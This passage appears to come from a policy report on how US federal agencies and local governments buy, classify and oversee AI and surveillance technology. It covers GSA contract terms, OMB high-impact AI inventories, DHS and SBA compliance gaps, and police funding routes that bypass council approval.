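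Other rules protect government data. Hosting and support companies may access the data only as far as the contract requires. The clause also protects "government usage context", meaning records of how the government used the model that could reveal its non-public activities. For example, a list of search topics might show which company an agency was investigating. When the contract ends, the supplier must delete government data and custom developments, including backups and versions of a model adjusted for the agency, unless the government directs otherwise.

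### Can a supplier limit lawful uses?

The final clause takes precedence over conflicting supplier policies and terms of service. A supplier can't, for example, use its standard terms to avoid the deletion rules or refuse tests that the clause permits.

This doesn't necessarily mean that a supplier must allow every lawful use. It depends on whether the supplier's restriction conflicts with a right that the clause gives the government. The March draft would have given the government a very broad right of use, so a supplier's ban on using its model for surveillance would have conflicted with it. GSA narrowed the licence in June, and Will's account of the later changes doesn't mention a return to the original wording. So suppliers can probably keep some restrictions, but a supplier that cares about one would be wise to negotiate it explicitly rather than leave it in a usage policy.

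Both sides of this dispute have reasonable arguments. An agency can't depend on a product if the supplier may withdraw permission for lawful work mid-contract. But many uses can be lawful before a legislature has considered what AI makes possible, and the supplier may know better than the agency where its model is unreliable. It is safer to agree on the permitted uses before the contract is awarded, because a later disagreement could interrupt a public service.

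### What changed after the objections

GSA narrowed the duties that a main contractor must pass on to other companies. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, had called these duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia argued, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Under the final text, the duties apply only to subcontractors that handle government data, so they probably would not apply to a developer that publishes a model and never sees an agency's files.

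GSA kept a distinction between fully open models, which publish their code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine a model's outputs), and models that publish only their weights. The main contractor doesn't have to pass on restrictions on foreign control for fully open models, but this exception doesn't cover weights-only models. The distinction makes some sense, because outsiders can examine public training data for problems that are hard to see in the weights alone.

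The rules on bias changed most clearly. The June draft banned suppliers from embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" in their models. The final clause instead calls for reasonable efforts to make models accurate and objective, and to have them acknowledge uncertainty. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). She considered the earlier requirement technically and contractually unworkable. GSA also adopted a definition of government usage context much like one she had proposed in July.

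Suppliers must still provide documents about the "unbiased AI principles" on request, and the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of EFF supports tests for bias but objects that people will disagree about what counts as ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, thinks the final clause is much less open to political misuse than the drafts but could still be used by officials to pressure a supplier.

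The right to suspend a model at any time makes this concern more serious. An agency needs that right when an AI system starts to harm people, and may not have time to prove the cause first. But an official could also use it against a supplier whose model gives politically unwelcome answers. GSA could reduce that risk without delaying urgent shutdowns by requiring a written reason soon after each suspension.

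## Do US federal agencies follow their AI rules?

Researchers and auditors checked whether federal agencies follow their AI rules before the current memoranda existed. Lawrence, Cui and Ho of Stanford University tried in 2022 to verify compliance with earlier AI orders, and GAO later reviewed the AI inventories of 23 civilian agencies. Twenty of them reported current or planned AI uses, but 15 had incomplete or inaccurate inventories, according to Sumability's *Federal Agencies Lagging in AI Management and Transparency*. The Biden administration then told agencies in a memorandum to publish compliance plans, but only about half had done so by late September 2024, according to *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans* (Tobin-Miyaji, 2024).

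Agencies have also complied unevenly with the Trump administration's memoranda. Some agencies' own records show missed deadlines, and at least one kept using high-impact AI without all the required safeguards. For many others, there is too little public information to tell whether they complied.

### How many uses are high-impact?

Most federal agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI uses, called a use-case inventory. OMB's combined inventory for 2025 has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, of which 1,818 were in operation or in pilots, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The inventory leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. About 12% of the entries, or roughly 430, were high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

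In 2024 agencies rated about 16% of their AI uses as affecting rights or safety, the two categories that high-impact AI replaced. The high-impact share in 2025 was lower, partly because NASA listed 425 uses, up from 18, and only one was high-impact. NASA's list grew mostly because it began to include research projects. Without NASA, the 2025 share would have been nearly 14%. The criteria also changed between the two years, so the rest of the fall doesn't prove that agencies became more lenient.

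The figures depend on what each agency chooses to report. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that some offices are unsure what to include, and that some agencies omit the identifiers needed to track a use from year to year. If one of those agencies renames a tool, outsiders may take it for a new one.

### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards for high-impact AI in place or stop using that AI. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their answers with their inventories. The table gives the main results from FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, with a judgement on what each one proves.

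| Agency | What it reported | What this proves |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | All safeguards in place for its one high-impact use; any use that fell short paused or stopped | Compliance, if its account is accurate |
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | Safeguards listed for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others retired or moved back to an earlier stage | Compliance, if its account is accurate |
| NASA | "Proper guardrails" for its one high-impact use, but monitoring unfinished and no completed independent review | Its statement and its inventory conflict |
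| State | Some safeguards for two high-impact uses, with no information about appeals | Little, as appeals are required only where appropriate |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | One deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet all the requirements | A breach, unless an exemption applied that the EPA didn't mention |
| Energy | Two deployed uses of Microsoft's Copilot relabelled as not high-impact | The safeguards no longer apply; the new label may or may not be right |
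| General Services Administration | No use stopped for non-compliance, but no risk ratings in its inventory | Nothing about high-impact AI |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | No reply and no updated inventory | Nothing about the safeguards themselves |

The deadline had some effect. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended everything that didn't meet the requirements, and VA stopped using four tools. Agencies that weren't ready had little excuse, because the current safeguards closely resemble those the Biden administration introduced in March 2024. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called two years "a pretty decent runway even for government agencies".

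FedScoop found few waivers in use. In the one it describes, the Department of Energy waived independent review of a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. But the department rated the tool as not high-impact, so it probably didn't need a waiver. FedScoop's report mentions no extensions.

Waivers may be rare because it is easier to relabel a use as not high-impact. A waiver removes one safeguard and comes with reporting duties, whereas relabelling removes all the safeguards. The Energy Department's decision on Copilot may well have been correct, since a general office assistant isn't necessarily used for important decisions. But readers can't tell whether an agency is correcting a label or evading the rules unless it explains the change.

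### What changed in Homeland Security's inventory

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) posted its updated AI inventory in July, about three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version and found several changes that DHS had not explained.

Customs and Border Protection (CBP) downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It gave no reason and deleted the safeguard details it had previously entered. OMB requires agencies to publish a summary of their reasons for such a decision, so this looks like a breach unless the summary appears elsewhere. In another case, DHS did give a reason. It wrote that its officers use a visa database with face recognition as an advanced search tool, and that the results aren't a principal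 basis for any decision.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tool that had been operating since September 2025 back to the pilot stage. It also deleted every entry about the tool's safeguards, all marked "in-progress". Pilots can be exempt from the safeguards, but the inventory contains no explanation for moving the tool back to that stage.

ICE also disclosed that it had been using a high-impact translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, although the January inventory had described the tool as not yet deployed. The public record was therefore wrong, regardless of what safeguards ICE had in place.

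Not every change reduced scrutiny. DHS raised its rating of a Transportation Security Administration screening tool to high-impact and described the tool's safeguards, though it said an appeal process was not applicable. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. FedScoop reports no official reason for the retirement, so it can't be attributed to the new rules.

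Mobile Fortify, an app ICE agents use to identify people from photographs, shows that a complete inventory entry can still tell the public little. ICE had used the app since May 2025 but by January 2026 had not finished the impact assessment or the monitoring protocols, FedScoop reported. This was not yet a breach of the April deadline. ICE later reported that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" but published no results or error rate, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). ICE says it does not own, train, test or evaluate the face-matching models, which CBP operates.

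GAO found in February that the January inventory contained the required information. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. EconoTimes describes their concern as a lack of detail about the risks and effects of particular systems. The two assessments address different things, since GAO did not establish whether the tools work well or how they affect people.

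Completed forms can also be wrong. In an earlier review, GAO found that DHS did not verify whether the entries in its inventory were AI, and that one of its two cybersecurity entries was not. EconoTimes reports that the department's inspector general later found that DHS had left 66 AI uses off the public list without formal justification, which outsiders could not have discovered by comparing two versions of the list.

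DHS didn't comment on the July changes before FedScoop published its article. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that DHS issued a new directive in October that lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on particular uses. Waiving an internal rule should not release DHS from OMB's memoranda, which have their own conditions for waivers, but one official can now lift a ban that exists only in the directive.

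### The Small Business Administration

The Small Business Administration (SBA) has a clearer record of non-compliance. It published no AI inventories for 2021 through 2024, although it was supposed to do so every year, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. SBA officials told GAO that until 2023 they believed the agency had nothing to report. In 2024 they compiled an internal list but did not publish it, citing staff turnover and a lack of documentation, ExecutiveGov reports. Yet Senator Joni Ernst pointed out in a 2024 letter that SBA had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect fraud in loan programmes.

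SBA finally published an inventory, with seven uses, in March 2026. In a September advisory, its inspector general credited the agency with "initial steps" but found that it had not finished its AI strategy or convened its AI governance board, and had no process for identifying high-impact uses, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026). SBA was among the agencies that reported no high-impact uses in April, but without a process for identifying them, it can't give much assurance that it has none.

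The inspector general also found that the inventory omitted a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. SBA signed a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir for a fraud prevention pilot in January 2026. If this is the same project, it may have started too late for the 2025 inventory. The dispute over whether the pilot is high-impact is more serious. The inspector general believes it is, but SBA managers said it was not, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. OMB presumes that AI for detecting fraud in government services is high-impact, so SBA should at least have to justify its view in writing.

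SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations. Its deputy chief information officer, Douglas Robertson, acknowledged that the agency had not met every requirement and said it was working to establish the missing policies and risk controls.

### Classification decides the burden

Like the managers at SBA, officials across the government have concluded that some AI uses that OMB presumes are high-impact don't need the safeguards. The combined 2025 inventory has 110 such entries. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* counts 49 at DHS, almost as many as the 55 uses DHS rated high-impact.

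Many of these decisions rest on the phrase "principal basis". For example, DHS says that ELITE, a tool ICE uses to find people, extracts addresses from documents such as warrants. It says officers check these leads before deciding what to do. Tech Policy Press objects that the tool helps ICE choose which neighbourhoods to raid. Both could be right, because even an officer who checks carefully is checking an address that the software supplied. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls the department's reliance on human review a fallacy.

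In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the federal government, applied similar reasoning to recruitment. It concluded in a memo that AI is generally not high-impact when agencies use it to write job announcements, evaluate applicants, check files before an offer or analyse hiring data (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

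Under OPM's memo, an official must independently review the supporting data and evaluate the reasoning before adopting the AI's work. OPM argues that this review supplies the justification for the decision, so the AI's output isn't a principal basis for it.

OPM's condition is demanding if agencies take it literally. Suppose an AI tool summarises 300 applications and recommends 20 people for interviews. A manager who reads only those 20 files has independently reviewed those applicants but not the other 280, for whom the tool's output was surely a principal basis for the result. To meet the condition, someone would have to look at the other 280 files too, which would use up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

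ICE treated its own AI résumé-screening tool as high-impact before retiring it this year. Under OPM's memo, another agency could introduce a similar tool without testing it first or monitoring it for adverse effects, provided that its officials reviewed the results properly. The exemption depends on that human review, but it removes two of the safeguards most likely to show whether the review works, so nobody has to check that it does.

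Anex-Ries welcomed the memo's clear instructions but said that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without counting as high-impact, and called the memo's treatment of applicant evaluations the "most striking example" of this wider problem. OPM reminds agencies that a high-impact rating doesn't prohibit a tool. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would cover far more systems, many of them harmless. Canada's directive handles this by covering tools that only assist a decision and setting lighter requirements for the less risky ones, whereas OMB's high-impact category applies either all its safeguards or none.

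### Will anyone have time to review the AI's work?

Human review takes staff, and some agencies have fewer than before. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said that keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas wants AI tools to do the work and then report back to staff.

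Rojas's conditions were that agents should have minimal privileges and a minimal role, and should run without a person only where the agency has a good risk management framework, has analysed its networks and monitors them continuously. These controls would limit the damage an agent could do to a computer system, but they would help less against a wrong decision about a farmer's application, which an agent can make without exceeding its privileges.

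One official's remarks don't establish what the department does or show that it has removed human review from a high-impact use. Officials elsewhere disagree with Rojas, including Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at CBP, who spoke in favour of keeping humans in the loop at the same event.

The remarks do identify a weakness in classifications that rely on human review. Suppose four officers, each working 40 hours a week, check 800 AI recommendations a week between them, which gives them 12 minutes for each one. If three officers leave and nobody replaces them, the fourth has three minutes, perhaps enough to read the recommendation but not the file behind it. The software and its inventory entry could stay the same. An agency that rated a tool as not high-impact because of its reviewers should therefore have to revisit the rating when it loses them. Publishing how many cases each reviewer handles,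 and how often reviewers reject the AI's output, would let outsiders see whether reviewers were still properly checking that output.

### Contracts made before or outside the rules

The inventories list uses of AI but contain little about how agencies bought it. GAO examined 44 contracts and other agreements behind 13 AI acquisitions at Defense, DHS, VA and the General Services Administration. The agreements date from September 2018 to February 2025, before OMB issued its current memorandum on buying AI, so gaps in the agreements don't violate the memorandum. GAO chose the cases for variety, so they can't be used to estimate how common a problem is.

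Two purchases show how an agency can end up without the contract terms it needs. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency wanted AI to help communities draft plans for reducing disaster damage. A new contract would have taken too long, so they used an existing one. This limited the AI terms they could add, and they couldn't require the supplier to test the planning features after the award. When the General Services Administration bought software for tracking building maintenance, it also received a chatbot it hadn't asked for, so it couldn't set requirements for the chatbot in advance.

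Some agreements fall outside the ordinary acquisition regulations. Congress allows certain agencies to use "other transaction agreements" for research, prototypes and some later production. In July 2025 the Department of Defense made such agreements, each worth up to $200 million, with four leading AI companies. The Air Force instead used a partnership with a nonprofit intermediary to support the development of a chatbot.

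Other transaction agreements are lawful and can attract companies that would otherwise avoid government work because of its accounting rules or demands for intellectual property. VA leaders told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time the technology may be out of date. But GAO has found that these agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency.

GAO's main criticism was that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases. OMB wants agencies to share such knowledge through an online repository, but officials said they weren't prepared to because their policies did not require them to collect it. One office may therefore repeat another's mistakes. All four agencies agreed to change their policies.

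### Who can impose a consequence?

The agency using an AI tool has the most direct power to enforce the rules, because it must stop any high-impact use that lacks the required safeguards, but it also wants to keep using the tool. OMB can demand inventories, compliance plans and other reports, and it has influence over agency budgets. However, FedScoop's reports on the April deadline and the late DHS update mention no OMB penalties. The memoranda do not provide for fines, unlike the ACLU's model bill for cities.

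Inspectors general can see records that outsiders can't, which is how they found SBA's unlisted pilot and the 66 missing DHS uses. They and GAO can recommend changes and publish their findings, but they can't switch a system off. SBA's inspector general will close the six recommendations only when the agency supplies evidence that it has carried them out.

Congress can do more, because it controls agencies' money and a statute, the Advancing American AI Act, requires agencies to publish an inventory. SBA had failed to publish four annual inventories, and GAO warned in May 2026 that the agency could continue to risk breaching the act unless it adopted procedures for publishing its inventory. Later that month the House Small Business Committee advanced a bill that would also require SBA to deliver an annual report on its use of AI.

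## How do grants, gifts and borrowed access avoid approval?

A city council ordinarily controls police equipment through spending. It sets the department's budget and votes on large contracts, so members have a chance to ask questions when the department buys equipment with city funds. They may never get that chance if a federal agency pays, a donor supplies the equipment, or another police force already owns it. Or the council may vote only on whether to accept money already awarded, when refusing means losing it.

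The ACLU's model bill would require a vote before an agency sought or accepted grants, gifts or borrowed access. But few places have such a law, and the United States has some 18,000 law enforcement agencies, according to *Democratizing Police Adoption of Surveillance Technology* (Crump, 2021). In most places, no rule requires police to get approval before using outside money or equipment.

### Crump's funding figures

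In the fullest study of the problem, *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (2016), Berkeley law professor Catherine Crump added up the main federal grants that local police could spend on surveillance equipment.

| Grant programme | Main purpose | Period | Total awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Homeland Security Program | Terrorism and other threats | 2003–2014 | $9.9 billion |
| Urban Areas Security Initiative | Terrorism in large, high-risk cities | 2003–2014 | $8.4 billion |
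| Justice Assistance Grants | Policing and criminal justice | 2003–2014 | Nearly $3.8 billion |
| Port Security Grant Program | Security at ports | From 2002 | Nearly $2.9 billion |
| Operation Stonegarden | Border security | 2008–2014 | $361 million |

These programmes awarded about $25 billion in all, but the money also paid for weapons, training and much else. Few of the programmes recorded how much went on surveillance. Justice Assistance Grants are a partial exception. In the 2012 programme year, 619 state and local governments used them to buy cameras for police cars or uniforms, 371 to buy video observation equipment, 284 to buy undercover surveillance equipment and 113 to buy licence-plate readers.

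Crump examined how Seattle, Oakland and the San Diego area had used federal grants. None of the grant programmes required approval from local elected officials or a written policy for using the technology. Crump chose the three places because journalists or advocacy groups had already exposed a controversy there and left good records. The cases therefore show how a council can lose control, but not how often this happens.

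### Seattle's drone

In 2008 the Seattle City Council authorised its police chief to accept about $3.6 million from the Department of Homeland Security. The ordinance described the money as funding for training emergency workers who would respond to terrorism, and didn't mention drones. In 2010 the police bought a drone with about $82,500 of the grant.

Council members found out about the drones from the news in 2012, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation had sued the Federal Aviation Administration for records of who was flying drones. One member, Nick Licata, later recalled asking where the drones had come from and hearing that the council had approved them two years earlier.

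The drone weighed just over two pounds, flew for about ten minutes and was too loud to follow anyone secretly. Crump doubts that it threatened civil liberties much or would have helped the police much. But the secrecy made it impossible to discuss the drone's merits calmly, and after a heated public hearing in February 2013 the mayor ended the programme.

Seattle's council did vote on a second project, a wireless network with 30 cameras, funded by nearly $5 million from Homeland Security. Police told members that the cameras would watch port facilities and the shoreline. In May 2012 the council accepted the money unanimously. The police then also put cameras in parts of downtown where many people lived and there were no port facilities. Journalists later reported that the network could track any device with wi-fi, and the city abandoned it.

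The council had approved the drone without knowing about it, and had approved the network based on an incomplete description. Bruce Harrell, who chaired the public safety committee and was normally an ally of the police, complained that oversight shouldn't be a game of "twenty questions". If police had been required to name each technology before applying for a grant, the council would have known about the drone. But someone would also have had to check what the police said to find out that their description of the network was incomplete.

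### Oakland's two-minute review

Oakland's staff were much more open. In 2009 they told the council in a memorandum that the city and its port were applying for a federal grant to build a Domain Awareness Center, which would combine existing cameras and sensors in one system. They said the project could eventually cover the whole city. However, the memorandum reached the council only three days before the application deadline and didn't include a request for approval.

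In July 2010 the council's public safety committee considered whether to accept $2.9 million for the centre. No member asked a question and nobody from the public spoke. The committee approved the request unanimously in less than two minutes. The full council then approved it in a single vote with 64 other items that staff considered uncontroversial.

Three years later, staff asked the council to accept up to $2 million more and connect more cameras. This time dozens of residents objected, partly because Edward Snowden had just revealed the scale of the National Security Agency's surveillance. Before the vote, Libby Schaaf, a council member who later became mayor, warned that refusing the money that night could lose the city valuable resources. The council imposed some limits but accepted the money.

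By March 2014 opposition had grown so much that 149 people asked to speak at one meeting. A closely divided council restricted the centre to the port and disconnected 40 city traffic cameras. Residents and staff then wrote a privacy policy together, and the council adopted it unanimously in 2015. In the 2021 proposal, Crump describes the centre as largely gutted after the city had spent millions of federal dollars on it.

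This case shows that early notice isn't always enough. Oakland's staff had voluntarily done much of what Seattle's 2013 ordinance later required, but the council still missed the project's significance. Newer ordinances give council members an impact report and a public hearing, which should help if they lack information but won't help those who don't read the report. Busy members have little reason to read it when a grant covers the city's whole cost.

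### San Diego's regional body

No city council in the San Diego area had to consider the technology, because the grant went to the Automated Regional Justice Information System (ARJIS), which shares data among 82 local, state and federal agencies. ARJIS belongs to a regional association of 19 local governments that mostly deals with transport and housing.

In 2007 the US Department of Justice gave ARJIS $418,000, which it used to develop face recognition for officers on patrol. An officer photographed someone with a tablet, and the system compared the picture with local booking photos and returned up to ten possible matches. ARJIS seems to have first used it in 2011. By the time the public learned of it in November 2013, officers in 25 agencies were using it.

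Elected officials sat on the committee that oversaw ARJIS, but law enforcement held nine of its 15 votes, and a subcommittee made up almost entirely of police had more power in practice. Members of the association's board said afterwards they had been only dimly aware of the programme. ARJIS had tested several suppliers' products carefully, and it later adopted a reasonably protective policy that required officers to delete photos within a day. But residents had no obvious official to hold responsible, because one body had paid for the system, another had built it and many others used it.

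### Pandemic relief

The American Rescue Plan Act of 2021 gave state, local and tribal governments $350 billion in very flexible funding. Police in Washington State soon began buying surveillance equipment with it, according to Block's *Federal aid is supercharging local WA police surveillance tech*. Yakima County spent more than $600,000 to give every municipal police department in the county licence-plate readers, including departments in towns with fewer than 5,000 people. Spokane County used relief money to pay for most of a $5 million centre that combines camera feeds, plate readers and emergency calls.

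Elected county officials controlled this money, so it didn't avoid a vote as Seattle's drone did, but the votes could be brief. When Spokane County's commissioners considered software that searches video automatically, one of them mentioned that it included face recognition, which the sheriff's office had promised not to use. Nobody else discussed the purchase publicly, and the commissioners approved it unanimously.

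In Yakima, the county bought equipment for police who answer to town governments, so a town council that relies on its own budget to control the police would have had no purchase to vote on.

Federal records don't necessarily reveal such purchases either. Governments could report relief spending under a general category called "revenue replacement", and Block found that Yakima County's order of nearly 200 plate readers was not apparent from the federal data.

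### The Justice Department's police grants in 2026

Federal police grants now come with more political conditions. In June 2026 the Justice Department was offering cities and police more than a billion dollars if they cooperated with immigration enforcement, according to Anderson's *The DOJ is doling out local police grants* (2026). Putman's *DOJ unveils $700M in COPS grants* (2026) reports that the department opened $700 million in grants for hiring, training and technology that month.

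About $300 million more was for a new programme, the Model Cities Initiative. Congress provided the money in its 2025 tax and spending law, according to Michigan Public (2026). Amy Solomon, a former head of the department's grants office, told the station's partner NPR that the programme seemed to bypass the usual competitive peer review. In November the department announced awards to four jurisdictions, according to Roebuck's *DOJ announces nearly $300M for hiring, technology and crime reduction* (2026).

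The Department of Justice's call for applications (2026) allows cities to spend grant money on license plate readers, drones, "artificial intelligence systems" and much else. Cities don't have to contribute any money of their own, which removes one ordinary reason for a council to examine the plan. But recipients must agree to reimburse the federal government for certain costs if it later sends law enforcement to deal with a surge in crime or disorder.

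Unlike the programmes Crump studied, this one involves local legislators before the city applies. The mayor, the sheriff, the prosecutor and the local governing body, such as the city council, must all sign the application. Crump recommended in 2016 that elected officials sign off on applications before submission, because at that stage they can still suggest different equipment or drop the idea.

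But the signature gives a council much less control than an ordinance would. The application requires only an estimated budget, with a single line for technology, and doesn't require an impact report or a use policy for each product. The Justice Department approves the detailed plan and final budget after it has chosen the winners. A council could support "artificial intelligence systems" without knowing whether the police will buy a tool that searches video or an agent that acts on what it finds. It is also unclear whether the council must vote. When asked whether regional proposals needed formal approval from each governing body, the Department of Justice (2026) only referred applicants to the signature form.

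The programme also combines surveillance with services that many council members want, such as addiction treatment and help for victims of crime. In *Trump Administration Hijacks Police Grants to Leverage Local Police*, an ACLU article, Stanley (2026) objects that communities shouldn't have to give up privacy to get money for prevention programmes. Stanley is a committed opponent of the programme, but its published terms support this point. The department tells applicants that it wants integrated plans rather than single equipment purchases, so a council member who wants a clinic but not drones has to accept or reject both.

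### Gifts and free equipment

After Seattle gave up its drone programme, it donated the drone to Los Angeles in 2014. Los Angeles had no purchase to approve, but residents objected so strongly that the police never flew it. Public opposition took the place of a formal review, but only because people knew about the gift. A police foundation, a charity that raises private money for a department, could likewise buy equipment and donate it without the city signing a purchase contract.

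The federal government gives away equipment as well as money. By December 2014, local police had 44,275 night vision goggles from the Department of Defense. A White House review that year found that local elected officials were often not involved in decisions about such equipment. New Jersey passed a law in response to concerns about military surplus, requiring local governments to approve police requests for it.

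Companies can also supply technology to the police for free and charge someone else. In Texas, some departments used plate readers to find drivers who owed court fines. The supplier, Vigilant Solutions, provided the equipment free and added a 25% surcharge to what those drivers paid, according to an Electronic Frontier Foundation report that Block describes. A council that looked only at the police budget would see no cost, but the company had a financial interest in how many drivers the police stopped.

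Gifts can be harder to trace than grants because a federal grant usually leaves an application, an award and spending reports, while a private gift may leave only a letter. An approval rule therefore has to cover acceptance as well as purchase, however little the equipment costs.

### Borrowed access

An agency doesn't need to buy a technology or receive it as a gift if someone else will use it on the agency's behalf. San Diego's face recognition system was on 178 tablets in 2013, but officers without a tablet regularly emailed photos to colleagues who had one. This broke no rule, because ARJIS had built the system for its member agencies to share. Counting tablets would therefore have underestimated how widely the system was used.

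The same practice would be much more serious in San Francisco, which bans city departments from using face recognition. According to 48 Hills, Secure Justice's lawsuit over the police department's missing policies also alleges that the department outsourced face recognition to police in neighbouring Daly City and to a regional intelligence centre. The group says it obtained documents confirming this in 2021 and that the city failed to correct the problem after being notified.

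Boundaries between governments create similar gaps without anyone planning them. King County, which includes Seattle, banned its own departments from using face recognition in 2021, but the ban doesn't apply to city police forces there. Four of those forces had been experimenting with the technology since at least 2016, though Block could not establish whether they still used it.

Local police can also give outside agencies access to their surveillance data. Researchers at the University of Washington reported that police in Yakima, Vancouver (Washington) and Okanogan County fed license plate scans into commercial databases that federal immigration agents could search. The agents needed no approval from a local council to use data from cameras that local police had installed. San Francisco's police face a similar allegation over out-of-state searches of their plate data.

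### Evasion, or a rule that never applied?

Seattle offers the clearest example of police deliberately getting round a council. In the 2000s the council barred the use of certain funds for surveillance cameras in parks. It hadn't banned the cameras themselves, so the police could defeat the restriction's obvious purpose without breaking it. They found other money and switched on three cameras in Cal Anderson Park in 2008 without telling the council.

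The other cases are more ambiguous, and most involve no known breach.

| Case | Who paid or owned it | What elected officials did | Did the agency break a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle park cameras, 2008 | The police, with money the council hadn't barred | Restricted funding for cameras | Not technically, but it defeated the council's purpose |
| Seattle drone, 2010 | Homeland Security | Accepted a grant described as training | No known breach |
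| Oakland centre, 2010 | Homeland Security | Approved it with almost no scrutiny | No |
| San Diego face recognition, 2011 | Justice Department, through ARJIS | Knew little about it | No |
| Yakima County plate readers | Federal pandemic relief | County commissioners paid for them | No known breach |
| San Francisco face recognition | Other law enforcement agencies | Had banned its use | Alleged but not proved |

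The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Penalties might deter police who ignore a council's decision, but they would have made no difference in Oakland, where staff asked for permission and got it. In most of the cases in the table, the missing safeguard was a requirement to get informed approval for a named technology, whoever paid for it.

### Does approval before seeking funds work?

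Seattle's council adopted the first ordinance of this kind in 2013, after the disputes over the drone and the cameras. The ordinance required police to get the council's approval before acquiring surveillance equipment, whatever the source of the money. More than two years later, they had submitted no requests. Crump could not tell whether the ordinance had discouraged them or they were relying on its exceptions, one of which covered temporary use in a criminal investigation.

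Doug Klunder of the ACLU's Washington branch believed the ordinance had kept the camera network off because the police were unwilling to write the detailed rules it required. He also credited the ordinance with changing the department's habits. When police wanted limited face recognition software, they consulted privacy activists and got the council's approval, although the ordinance covered only equipment. This is encouraging, but it is one supporter's judgement.

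A city can refuse a technology more easily when it is paying for it, as a later vote in Seattle shows. In late 2022 the mayor proposed spending $1 million on gunshot detection, and the council rejected the proposal after members cited research that cast doubt on whether it worked. The council acted through the city budget, so the decision is better evidence of a council's ordinary power over local money than of what the surveillance ordinance can do.

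After the face recognition controversy, the board of San Diego's regional association decided that it must approve ARJIS's applications for federal grants before submission. But it rejected a proposal to give elected officials a majority on the committee that oversees ARJIS, and instead gave elected officials and law enforcement six votes each.

On 31 August 2026, the day before the deadline, New Orleans's leaders announced that they would not apply for a Model Cities grant, despite a budget crisis, according to Ludwig's *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police* (2026). Edith Romero of the local privacy group Eye on Surveillance credited opposition from residents and advocates. The decision supports Crump's argument about timing, but it isn't evidence that a legal requirement to seek approval would produce the same result elsewhere.

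In none of these cases did a council use a surveillance ordinance to stop a grant application. A council whose police are short of equipment will find it hard to turn down outside money, even at the application stage.

Grant deadlines can leave too little time for approval. Model Cities gave applicants 90 days, which is how long San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board may take to review a technology before the council considers it. A city that followed such a process could miss a useful grant. San Diego's regional association created a faster procedure for urgent applications. To keep a grant available, a council could also approve the application on condition that nobody buys anything until it has voted on the specific product.

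Borrowed access is harder to control because a city ordinance binds only that city's departments. San Francisco can forbid its officers to request a face recognition search, but it can't make Daly City refuse one. State or federal funding conditions could bind both agencies, and Crump argues that only the federal government can act on a large enough scale. Until it does, a city could require its officers to log every search they ask an outside agency or company to run. An auditor could then check that log against the other agency's records without waiting for an advocacy group to obtain emails about the searches.

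## How do free trials and small purchases avoid approval?

Staff can also bring in AI that costs too little to trigger a review. Johnson and colleagues, mainly at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh, found that this is common in US cities. They concluded that most AI reaches them without a formal solicitation, through purchasing cards, free subscriptions, donations and contracts that other governments negotiated.

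### The seven-city study

The researchers interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in IT or innovation departments, and several led those departments. In interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, the employees explained step by step how their city would buy an AI product. The researchers then compared these accounts with the purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates they could get. For example, when interviewees mentioned price limits, the researchers looked up each city's limits in its handbook.

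The finding about "most" AI comes from these interviews, not from a count of purchases. A count would have been difficult because some interviewees whose job was to oversee AI did not know which tools their colleagues were using. The researchers found interviewees through professional contacts and referrals, so large cities were overrepresented, and they didn't interview suppliers or residents. The study is therefore good evidence that staff often use these routes, but it can't be used to estimate the share of AI that arrives through each one.

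### What each route skips

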